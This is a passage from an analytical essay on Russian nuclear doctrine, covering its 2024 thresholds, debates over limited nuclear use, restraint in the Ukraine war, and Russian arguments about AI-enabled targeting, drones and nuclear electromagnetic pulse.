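The condition about air attack answers Sokov's 2020 question of why only ballistic missiles should count when Russia had always feared cruise missiles too. It matches the massed aerospace attack that Russian planners prepare for, and Russia could act on it before anything had exploded. Putin did not define "massive". Sokov had also asked how Moscow would guard against false alarms like those of 1983 and 1995, and a mix of drones, decoys and aircraft is harder to interpret than a missile launch.

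The rule on joint attacks is plainly about Ukraine and its Western suppliers. It is not among the conditions for nuclear use, so Western support for a Ukrainian attack does not by itself meet the threshold. But the rule widens the group of countries that Russia might hold responsible once one of those conditions is met.

The change in the main threshold matters more. Since Russia claims Crimea and four other Ukrainian regions as its own, a Ukrainian offensive to recover them could count as a threat to Russian territorial integrity. Putin would decide whether such a threat is "critical".

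Moscow had apparently not replaced the text by late 2026.

### Did Russia plan to "escalate to de-escalate"?

The Trump administration asserted in its February 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that Moscow threatened and rehearsed limited first use of nuclear weapons. It said this suggested a mistaken belief that such use could "paralyze the United States and NATO" and end a war on Russia's terms. It proposed a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, later named the W76-2, so that the United States could answer a small nuclear strike with one of its own. The scenario Western analysts discussed most was a Russian seizure of the Baltic states, followed by nuclear threats to stop NATO from taking them back, whereas in the 1999 article Russia was under attack.

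Olga Oliker and Andrey Baklitskiy replied the same month in War on the Rocks' *The Nuclear Posture Review and Russian ‘De-Escalation’*. They judged the evidence that Russia had lowered its nuclear threshold to be weak. Few exercises seemed to include nuclear strikes in a conventional war, and none clearly rehearsed a small strike early on. Russia had mostly inherited its large stock of non-strategic weapons, and having them did not prove that it planned to use them in a particular way. Putin's threats had been more careful than those of Russian pundits. A secret low threshold would be self-defeating, because a threat can only deter an enemy that knows about it. They accepted that Russian plans may have looked like "escalate to de-escalate" around 2000.

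Russian officials deny having such a plan. Anatoly Antonov, then ambassador to Washington, told doubters in 2019 to read the military doctrine. Ryan considers that pointless because the doctrine sets out policy, not how the forces would fight. He relies on professional military writing, including a 2015 article in which Colonels Polegaev and Alferov argued that only the threat of pre-emptive nuclear action could deter a regional or large-scale war. But officers often write such articles because they want to change policy. Oliker and Baklitskiy take the fact that these articles keep appearing as a sign that advocates of a lower nuclear threshold have lost the argument inside the government.

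Kofman and Fink (2020), in *Escalation Management and Nuclear Employment in Russian Military Strategy*, drew on a study of more than 700 Russian-language military articles. They reject both the American label and the claim that Russia has no strategy for limited nuclear use. What they describe is a series of steps that depends on the size of the war:

- In a local war, such as one against a single neighbour, Russia relies on conventional forces.
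- In a regional war against a coalition such as NATO, it begins with a few conventional precision strikes and nuclear threats. It might then explode a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, or strike enemy troops or a target in a third country.
- In a large-scale war, it expects to fight with non-strategic nuclear weapons and to make limited use of strategic ones.

The earlier steps are meant to inflict a "dose" of damage large enough to make the enemy stop, while leaving it a way out. The political leadership has to authorise each move.

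Kofman and Fink's account best explains why officers kept refining limited strikes while the official threshold stayed high. It also suggests that the American claim is half right, because the Russian military has thought seriously about limited nuclear use, but the public evidence does not show that it planned to use nuclear weapons early to keep territory it had seized.

### A break in 2020?

Sokov saw the 2020 principles as a clarification of a policy that had hardly changed in two decades, but he was puzzled that Russia now promised "unacceptable damage", McNamara's standard for all-out retaliation. In earlier doctrines, Russia had promised damage in proportion to the conflict, just enough to outweigh what the aggressor hoped to gain. Sokov thought the new threat was hardly credible as a response to every attack.

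Sidharth Kaushal and Darya Dolzikova, writing for RUSI in August 2025, see the dropping of flexible language as a real break. They argue that a small nuclear strike is safe for Russia only if the rest of its arsenal can survive whatever the United States does next. If an American president believed that US forces could destroy most of that arsenal and intercept the rest, a small Russian strike would give him a reason to try, and Russia would have given up surprise for very little. If Russia fears this, it has reason to threaten massive retaliation instead and to keep its forces on high alert.

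They think the fear became acute between 2017 and 2020, as the United States left the treaty on ground-launched missiles and developed the W76-2. The same submarine missile carries both the W76-2 and much more powerful warheads, so Russian radar operators could not tell a limited American reply from the start of a disarming attack. If this is right, the American answer to "escalate to de-escalate" made small Russian strikes less attractive, but it also gave Moscow a reason to treat any ballistic missile launch as grounds for nuclear use.

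Some evidence supports Kaushal and Dolzikova's inference that limited nuclear options have lost credibility. Articles about American counterforce multiplied in Russian military journals, especially after 2020. In 2024 Sergei Avakyants, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, and two well-known foreign policy writers criticised Russia for returning to a Cold War reliance on large-scale retaliation. But Kaushal and Dolzikova found no Russian author who directly admits that limited options have lost credibility, and Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based strategic missiles, regards the counterforce threat as distant. Russia also insists on keeping the scale, time and place of nuclear use unpredictable, which leaves room for a small strike. The shift away from limited use is therefore clearer in Russia's declarations than in any plans it may be making.

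The war in Ukraine has exposed another problem with measured strikes. Ukraine claims to have intercepted about 67% of two main types of Russian cruise missile. At that rate, if each missile's chances are independent, Russia would have to fire six nuclear-armed missiles to be 90% sure that at least one arrived, and there would be an almost one-in-three chance that three or more got through. An enemy could easily mistake such a salvo for a much larger attack than a warning strike. RUSI cautions that European air defences are still thin, and that Russia's new Oreshnik ballistic missile can get past many of them.

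### Did better conventional weapons reduce the reliance?

If Russia relies on nuclear weapons because of conventional weakness, it should have relied on them less as it acquired its own precision weapons. Putin suggested this in 2012, when he wrote that nuclear forces would keep their importance until Russia had new weapons that could do a comparable job. In 2014 Russia added non-nuclear deterrence, or deterrence by the threat of conventional damage, to its military doctrine. From 2015 it fired its new Kalibr and Kh-101 cruise missiles at targets in Syria.

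Russia did raise its declared threshold for nuclear use in 2010, when it replaced "situations critical for national security" with a threat to the state's existence. But it did so before it had many of the new missiles. The Kh-101 was only entering service, in small numbers. Minic adds that Russian leaders at the time worried more about local wars and subversion than about a conventional war with NATO.

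Russia's arsenal changed less than its doctrine. Akimenko (2021) argues in *Russia and strategic non-nuclear deterrence* that if conventional inferiority were the main reason Russia relied on nuclear weapons, it should have invested less in them as its conventional weapons improved. Instead it built up both. Many of its new missiles can carry either kind of warhead, so modernising one force also modernised the other. Kofman and Fink found that conventional weapons had taken over the early steps of a regional war, but that no number of them would persuade the Russian military to give up non-strategic nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons frighten people more and cost less for their effect.

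Russia's limited stock of conventional missiles is part of the explanation. Its navy and air force had around 1,300 cruise missiles in 2020, according to RUSI. Konstantin Sivkov, formerly of the General Staff, estimated that seriously disrupting one air base in a large war would take about 18. At that rate, all 1,300 would disrupt roughly 70 bases, leaving none for ports, command posts or missile defences. Akimenko cites production estimates of little more than 100 Kalibrs and about 50 Iskanders a year.

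Conventional weakness therefore explains much of Russia's reliance on nuclear weapons. Russia came to rely on them less for small wars, where its new conventional missiles were sufficient, but continued to rely on them for a war with NATO, where those missiles were not. Weakness also helps explain why Russia lowered its nuclear threshold in 2024, since the war in Ukraine had by then worn down its army. But it does not explain what Russia wants to achieve with nuclear threats. Minic argues that the 2024 doctrine chiefly serves the Kremlin's imperial ambitions in the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe. A country weaker than NATO can still use nuclear threats to keep NATO from helping a neighbour it has invaded.

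### The thresholds in the Ukraine war

Putin began making such threats on the first day of the invasion in February 2022, and three days later he ordered Russia's deterrence forces onto special alert. That September, with his army in retreat, he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and promised to defend them by all available means. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said there had been a genuine risk of nuclear use that autumn. But Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November, six weeks after declaring it Russian territory, without using nuclear weapons.

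Later events came closer to meeting the written conditions for nuclear use. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, which Russia relies on in deciding whether to retaliate. In August Ukrainian troops invaded the Kursk region, and they still held part of it when Putin signed the new doctrine. Ukraine fired American ballistic missiles into Russia that same day. Two days later Russia fired an Oreshnik missile without a nuclear warhead at Dnipro. It also did not use nuclear weapons after the drone attack on its bombers in June 2025.

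Russia only "reserves the right" to use nuclear weapons, so it broke no promise by holding back. Its restraint does show that an event can fit the wording of a condition for nuclear use without leading to it. That restraint is weaker evidence of how Russia would act in a war with NATO. Ukraine cannot threaten Russia's nuclear arsenal as a whole, and NATO has kept its own forces out of the fighting, perhaps partly because of Russia's threats. Minic finds that Ukrainian resistance and Western support had made Russia's style of deterrence partly obsolete by 2022. Russian officers soon called for changes, and from 2023 Moscow backed its rhetoric with concrete measures.

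*Rysk kärnvapendoktrin vid ett vägskäl* (Delaryd, 2026) summarises an October 2026 report by Ian Anthony of FOI, the Swedish defence research agency. Anthony thinks Russia planned the invasion of Ukraine as a local war that it could win without nuclear weapons. Moscow increasingly describes it as a struggle with Europe or the whole West, which blurs the line between a local war and a regional war, in which its doctrine allows nuclear use. He sees signs of a serious internal debate about the role of nuclear weapons, and recent statements by Russian leaders suggest they may consider using them in more situations than before. He also warns that if Russia were defeated, the regime might come to see escalation as necessary, even against the European countries that support Kyiv.

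## AI-enabled targeting and drones in Russian arguments

The older Russian fear that a disarming attack could destroy the country's nuclear deterrent now includes the possibility that AI might find launchers that human analysts miss. Vasily Kashin, who directs an international studies centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, makes a separate argument about fighting with nuclear weapons. He thinks armies built on AI and drones are unusually vulnerable to nuclear weapons, which makes those weapons useful on the battlefield again.

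### Finding a launcher that hides

AI-enabled targeting uses machine learning to find, track and assign targets faster than human staffs can. A mobile launcher survives by staying hidden. Satellite cameras photograph large parts of Russia, but cloud and darkness block them. Radar satellites can take images through cloud, though these are harder to read. Other sensors pick up radio transmissions, and a drone can watch one area for hours if nobody shoots it down. Together these sources produce more data than analysts can study in time.

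Software can search the images for vehicles of the right size and shape and compare them with radio signals from the same place. It can then use a road map to work out where a launcher might have gone since the last sighting, and point the next satellite or drone there. If this works often enough, scattered sightings become a continuous track. In the survivor formula, this moves launchers from U (those the attacker has not located) to L (those it has).

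AI that finds hidden launchers could greatly reduce the number that survive. In the earlier example, the attacker had located 200 of 300 launchers and aimed two weapons at each, and about 108 launchers survived. If AI finds 80 of the 100 hidden launchers, about 31 survive, made up of the 20 still hidden and about 11 of the 280 located. The attacker needs 160 more missiles, but not better ones.

A sighting goes out of date quickly, however. After an hour, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within a 40 km radius, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres, although roads narrow the search. A cruise missile would need two and a half hours to reach the most distant Russian bases, by which time the launcher could be 100 km away. The attacker therefore has to track the launcher throughout the missile's flight and send the missile corrections. If the attacker loses track of half of the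 80 newly found launchers before impact, about 70 survive in total.

Decoys also help the defender. Suppose Russia puts out 80 dummy launchers that the software misidentifies as real, and the attacker has no extra missiles. The attacker can then aim only one missile at each of the 160 real and dummy launchers, and about 44 real launchers survive.

| Illustrative case | Surviving launchers | Warheads arriving |
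|---|---|---|
| AI finds none of the 100 hidden launchers | 108 | 388 |
| AI finds 80 of them | 31 | 80 |
| AI finds 80 but loses half before impact | 70 | 236 |
| AI finds 80, along with 80 decoys | 44 | 132 |

As before, each survivor fires four warheads and the defence stops 44 in total.

False alarms are a further problem, because Russia has far more lorries than missile launchers. If software checked a million lorry-sized objects, wrongly flagged one in a thousand, and recognised 90 of 100 real launchers, it would produce 1,000 false alerts and 90 correct ones, so only about one alert in twelve would be real. A second type of sensor would eliminate many of the false alerts, but checking takes time, and the launcher can move.

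The best-known attempt to hunt mobile launchers from the air was in the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud missiles and their launchers. A US Air Force survey afterwards found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but Iraq was much easier to search than Russia would be, because the coalition controlled the air and Iraq is about a fortieth of Russia's size.

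Submarines are even harder to find, because light and radio waves barely penetrate seawater. AI can help pick out a faint engine noise in a sonar recording, but only if a sensor was close enough to record it.

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, warn that AI could help an attacker locate mobile missiles, submarines and command systems. They still expect large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, because an attacker must destroy hardened and scattered targets as well as find them. The risk is greater for India, Pakistan and North Korea. Better tracking would also matter less to Russia if it came to rely mainly on silos, as Kaushal forecasts, because an attacker already knows where silos are.

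### Less time to decide

AI may endanger Russia's deterrent sooner by affecting the people who command it. Armies increasingly use software to summarise intelligence, predict what an enemy will do and recommend a response. SIPRI says officers tend to accept its output with little scrutiny, especially when short of time and unable to see how the system reached its conclusion. The software is better at calculating where a missile will land than at judging what the enemy intends. Misjudging intent is most dangerous in countries such as Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes of a warning.

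As with missile defence, beliefs about AI could be dangerous even if they are wrong. If either president thought software had found Russia's launchers, he might be more willing to strike first.

Dmitry Stefanovich, a research fellow at the Moscow institute IMEMO, also worries about command systems. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, expects AI to process data from observation satellites, radars and early-warning systems over the next decade, but does not claim that it can find mobile launchers. In his discussion of space and cyberspace, he calls strikes on the systems that control nuclear forces the greatest threat. But he thinks few technologies are stabilising or destabilising in themselves, and the same data processing could help Russia detect an attack and hide from reconnaissance.

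This leads him towards arms control. He argues that non-nuclear weapons are becoming able to perform the strategic tasks of nuclear ones, which is why Moscow wants limits on all strategic weapons, offensive and defensive. He also accepts that conventional hypersonic missiles can delay nuclear use in a war. A Russian government could agree with all of this without lowering its nuclear threshold.

Stefanovich is less open to American proposals for "meaningful human control" of AI in nuclear command. He calls them "rather cynical", because the US military itself wants to use AI in this field. His example is software from the American company Anduril that will process data from military satellites, including missile-warning satellites. But software can process warning data without deciding whether to launch, so the example does not show that Washington is breaking its own principle.

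### Kashin's case for battlefield use

In *ИИ и новая ядерная эпоха* ("AI and the new nuclear age"), a column in the newspaper Kommersant on 11 October, Kashin (2026) calls the idea that AI will revolutionise war a dangerous illusion. He argues that the countermeasures AI and drones provoke will matter more than the technologies themselves. Factories are already mass-producing microwave weapons, lasers and automated guns to stop drones, but he thinks the deeper change may be a new way of using nuclear weapons.

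He argues that people came to see nuclear weapons as political instruments, and "not quite weapons", because of conditions that no longer hold. During the Cold War, planners meant to destroy troops and infrastructure by exploding battlefield nuclear weapons on or near the ground. This would have done terrible damage to the environment for little military gain. With luck, he writes, a nuclear artillery shell would have destroyed the position of one company, usually 100 to 200 soldiers.

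A high-altitude nuclear explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disrupt or damage electronics. Kashin thinks that during the Cold War this would have interrupted communications and blinded air-defence radars only temporarily. Armies could have kept fighting because they had protected their main equipment against the pulse, which is partly why that equipment was so expensive and bulky.

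He argues that armies that fight mainly with AI and drones are different because they most need control of the electromagnetic spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry their video, commands and navigation signals. He considers nuclear weapons the most powerful means of gaining that control, so this mid-20th-century technology could neutralize AI and drones, the main technology of the 21st century.

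Kashin applied the same reasoning to civilian life in a radio interview on 24 November, which the Moscow station Govorit Moskva (2026) reported in *В ВШЭ констатировали усиление роли ядерного оружия*. He said that today's digital economy is several orders of magnitude more vulnerable to limited nuclear use than the economy of the 1970s and 1980s, and that a single use could stop payments and essential services across a huge territory. *«Роль ядерного оружия не только не снижается, но и значительно растет»* ("The role of nuclear weapons is not declining but growing considerably"; Kommersant, 2026) had already discussed drones and the nuclear pulse in August.

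Kashin's argument applies even if the United States cannot disarm Russia. It also concerns local conflicts, where Kofman and Fink found that the Russian military relies on conventional forces. It would therefore extend the role of nuclear weapons to wars that do not threaten Russia's existence.

### Would it work?

Kashin is right that modern armies depend on their communications. Alexei Chadaev, who heads the Russian drone developer Ushkuynik, similarly predicts in Life.ru's *«Решают не дроны, а связь»* (2026) that communications and AI, more than drones, will be the decisive weapons of the future.

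The evidence on the effects of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse is old and mixed. In 1962 an American test high above the Pacific put out a few hundred street lights in distant Hawaii, though most of Honolulu's lights stayed on. Lingering radiation from the test also crippled several satellites. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan that year damaged telephone and power lines. Today's electronics are more delicate and far more numerous, but no country has tested such an explosion on a modern city or army, so "several orders of magnitude" is a guess.

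Drones are also becoming less dependent on radio. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) describes Russian attack drones that use AI to navigate by camera, so jamming does not stop them. Ushkuynik makes drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Neither design protects a drone's circuits from an electromagnetic pulse. But a small device with short wires generally picks up less energy than a power line or a telephone network, so the pulse might harm towns behind the front more than drones at the front. An army can also shield its command posts and keep spare drones in metal containers. Since the drones are cheap and the pulse is brief, the attacker might have only a short time to exploit the disruption.

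Russia's own forces would be exposed to the same explosion. They also rely on drones and digital communications, and switching everything off beforehand might alert the enemy. The explosion could also damage satellites belonging to China and other countries. Such an attack would best suit a state that is losing the drone war badly enough to want both sides to stop using drones. This is a narrower case than the general rise in nuclear weapons' value that Kashin describes.

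A nuclear reply is the greatest danger. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere might kill few people directly, and a Russian president could hope that NATO would treat it as something less than a nuclear attack. But it might also disable radars and communications just when American commanders were trying to tell whether Russia's main strike was coming. Kaushal and Dolzikova object that small nuclear strikes invite an attack on the rest of Russia's arsenal, and that objection applies here too. The political scientist Andreas Umland argued in the Polish magazine Nowa Europa Wschodnia in November 2026 that nuclear use could do Moscow more harm than good.

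The microwave weapons Kashin mentions are a safer way to attack electronics, because they can disable drones over a small area without starting a nuclear war. A nuclear pulse reaches farther, but a commander in a local conflict rarely needs to disable electronics across a whole region.

According to RUSI's *Russia’s Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons and Its Views of Limited Nuclear War*, Russia designed its battlefield nuclear weapons to deter or defeat a technologically superior opponent, though it was unlikely to deploy them in Ukraine. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, in *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons*, thinks they have limited use on the battlefield but that Russia is probably revising their role in practice. Kashin gives a new reason for relying on these weapons against a technologically superior opponent, which was already their purpose. The argument is strongest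 for an enemy like NATO, which could also respond with nuclear weapons.

### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones to attack bombers in Russia's nuclear force at up to five airbases, according to National Security Journal. Ukraine's security service had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries, which drivers parked near the bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control to release the drones. SIPRI lists strikes on bomber bases among Ukraine's uses of AI-enabled drones.

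Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, a figure that Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s war is just beginning, next battlefield will be invisible* repeats. Two US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. Even by the American estimate, the loss was serious for a bomber force that numbered only about 60 the following March. Russia's Defence Ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire, and a deputy foreign minister said that Russia would repair the damaged ones. Five days later Russia bombarded Kyiv and other cities with missiles and drones, in what the ministry called a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts".

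The attack supports the Russian fear in one respect, because a state without nuclear weapons damaged part of Russia's nuclear force thousands of kilometres from the front, with almost no warning. But Ukraine did not need AI to find the bombers, which stood in the open at well-known bases. Its achievement was getting its weapons close enough to hit them. Small drones can wreck a fuelled aircraft but cannot break open a silo, and the attack did not damage Russia's missiles or submarines.

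The 2024 doctrine's condition on massed air attack also did not cover this attack, because it applies to drones that cross Russia's border in flight and these took off inside Russia. Moscow could have invoked the separate condition on attacks against sites it needs for nuclear retaliation, but did not. Shelters, guards and checks on lorries would protect the bombers better than another change to the doctrine.

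### Russians who draw the opposite lesson

Some Russians argue that drones have made nuclear weapons less valuable. Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone centre, wrote in the newspaper Izvestia that drones had wiped out the "sacredness of the nuclear sword", as Lenta.ru reported in *В России признали обнуление «сакральности ядерного меча»* (2026). He argued that in the past, a state without nuclear weapons would rarely attack one that had them.

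Kuzyakin also drew a lesson from Iran's cheap drones in the US-Israeli war on the country that began in February 2026. According to RuNews24's *«Ядерный меч сломан»* (2026), he asked whether a country should use nuclear weapons against a regional power whose drones had driven the strongest fleet out of the Persian Gulf. The question seems to imply that nuclear weapons would be disproportionate. American AI might have been the more obvious subject for a Russian worried about a disarming attack. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the AI-enabled Maven system had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, although that total does not show how many were mobile launchers in hiding.

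Zhou (2026), a retired Chinese colonel, agrees with him about Ukraine. *Russia’s grinding war in Ukraine shows the impotence of nuclear weapons* argues that the world's biggest nuclear arsenal has not helped Russia on the battlefield. Kashin could answer that Russia has never used its nuclear weapons there. But Russia has had strong reasons not to, and cheaper drones do not remove those reasons.

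### What officials have said

The explicit arguments linking AI to nuclear weapons come from academics. Stefanovich and Kashin work at state institutions, but neither speaks for the government, and it is unclear how far the General Staff agrees with them. AI was not among the main fears that CNA found in Russian military writing in 2025.

Official Russian texts and statements are clearer about drones than about AI. The 2024 nuclear doctrine names drones but does not mention AI. On 23 November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote in a law journal that Russia had the right, and sometimes the duty, to use every means of defence, including nuclear weapons. He added that Ukrainian and Western actions had already created situations in which the doctrine allowed nuclear use, but that Moscow had seen no "direct necessity" for it. The Institute for the Study of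 War, an American research group, thinks he wanted to frighten Western governments into stopping Ukraine's drone and missile strikes, according to Vlasti.net's *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику* (2026).

In practice, the Defence Ministry has responded to those strikes by improving air defences. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Defence Minister Andrei Belousov promised a layered, nationwide anti-drone system by November.

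Putin warned in November that AI could do harm, including in military affairs, according to *Страшнее ядерной бомбы* (2026), in the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. The headline's comparison with a nuclear bomb came from a military commentator, Yuri Knutov. Despite Putin's warning, Russia has resisted international discussion of the subject at the United Nations, where in December 2024 only Russia and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain.
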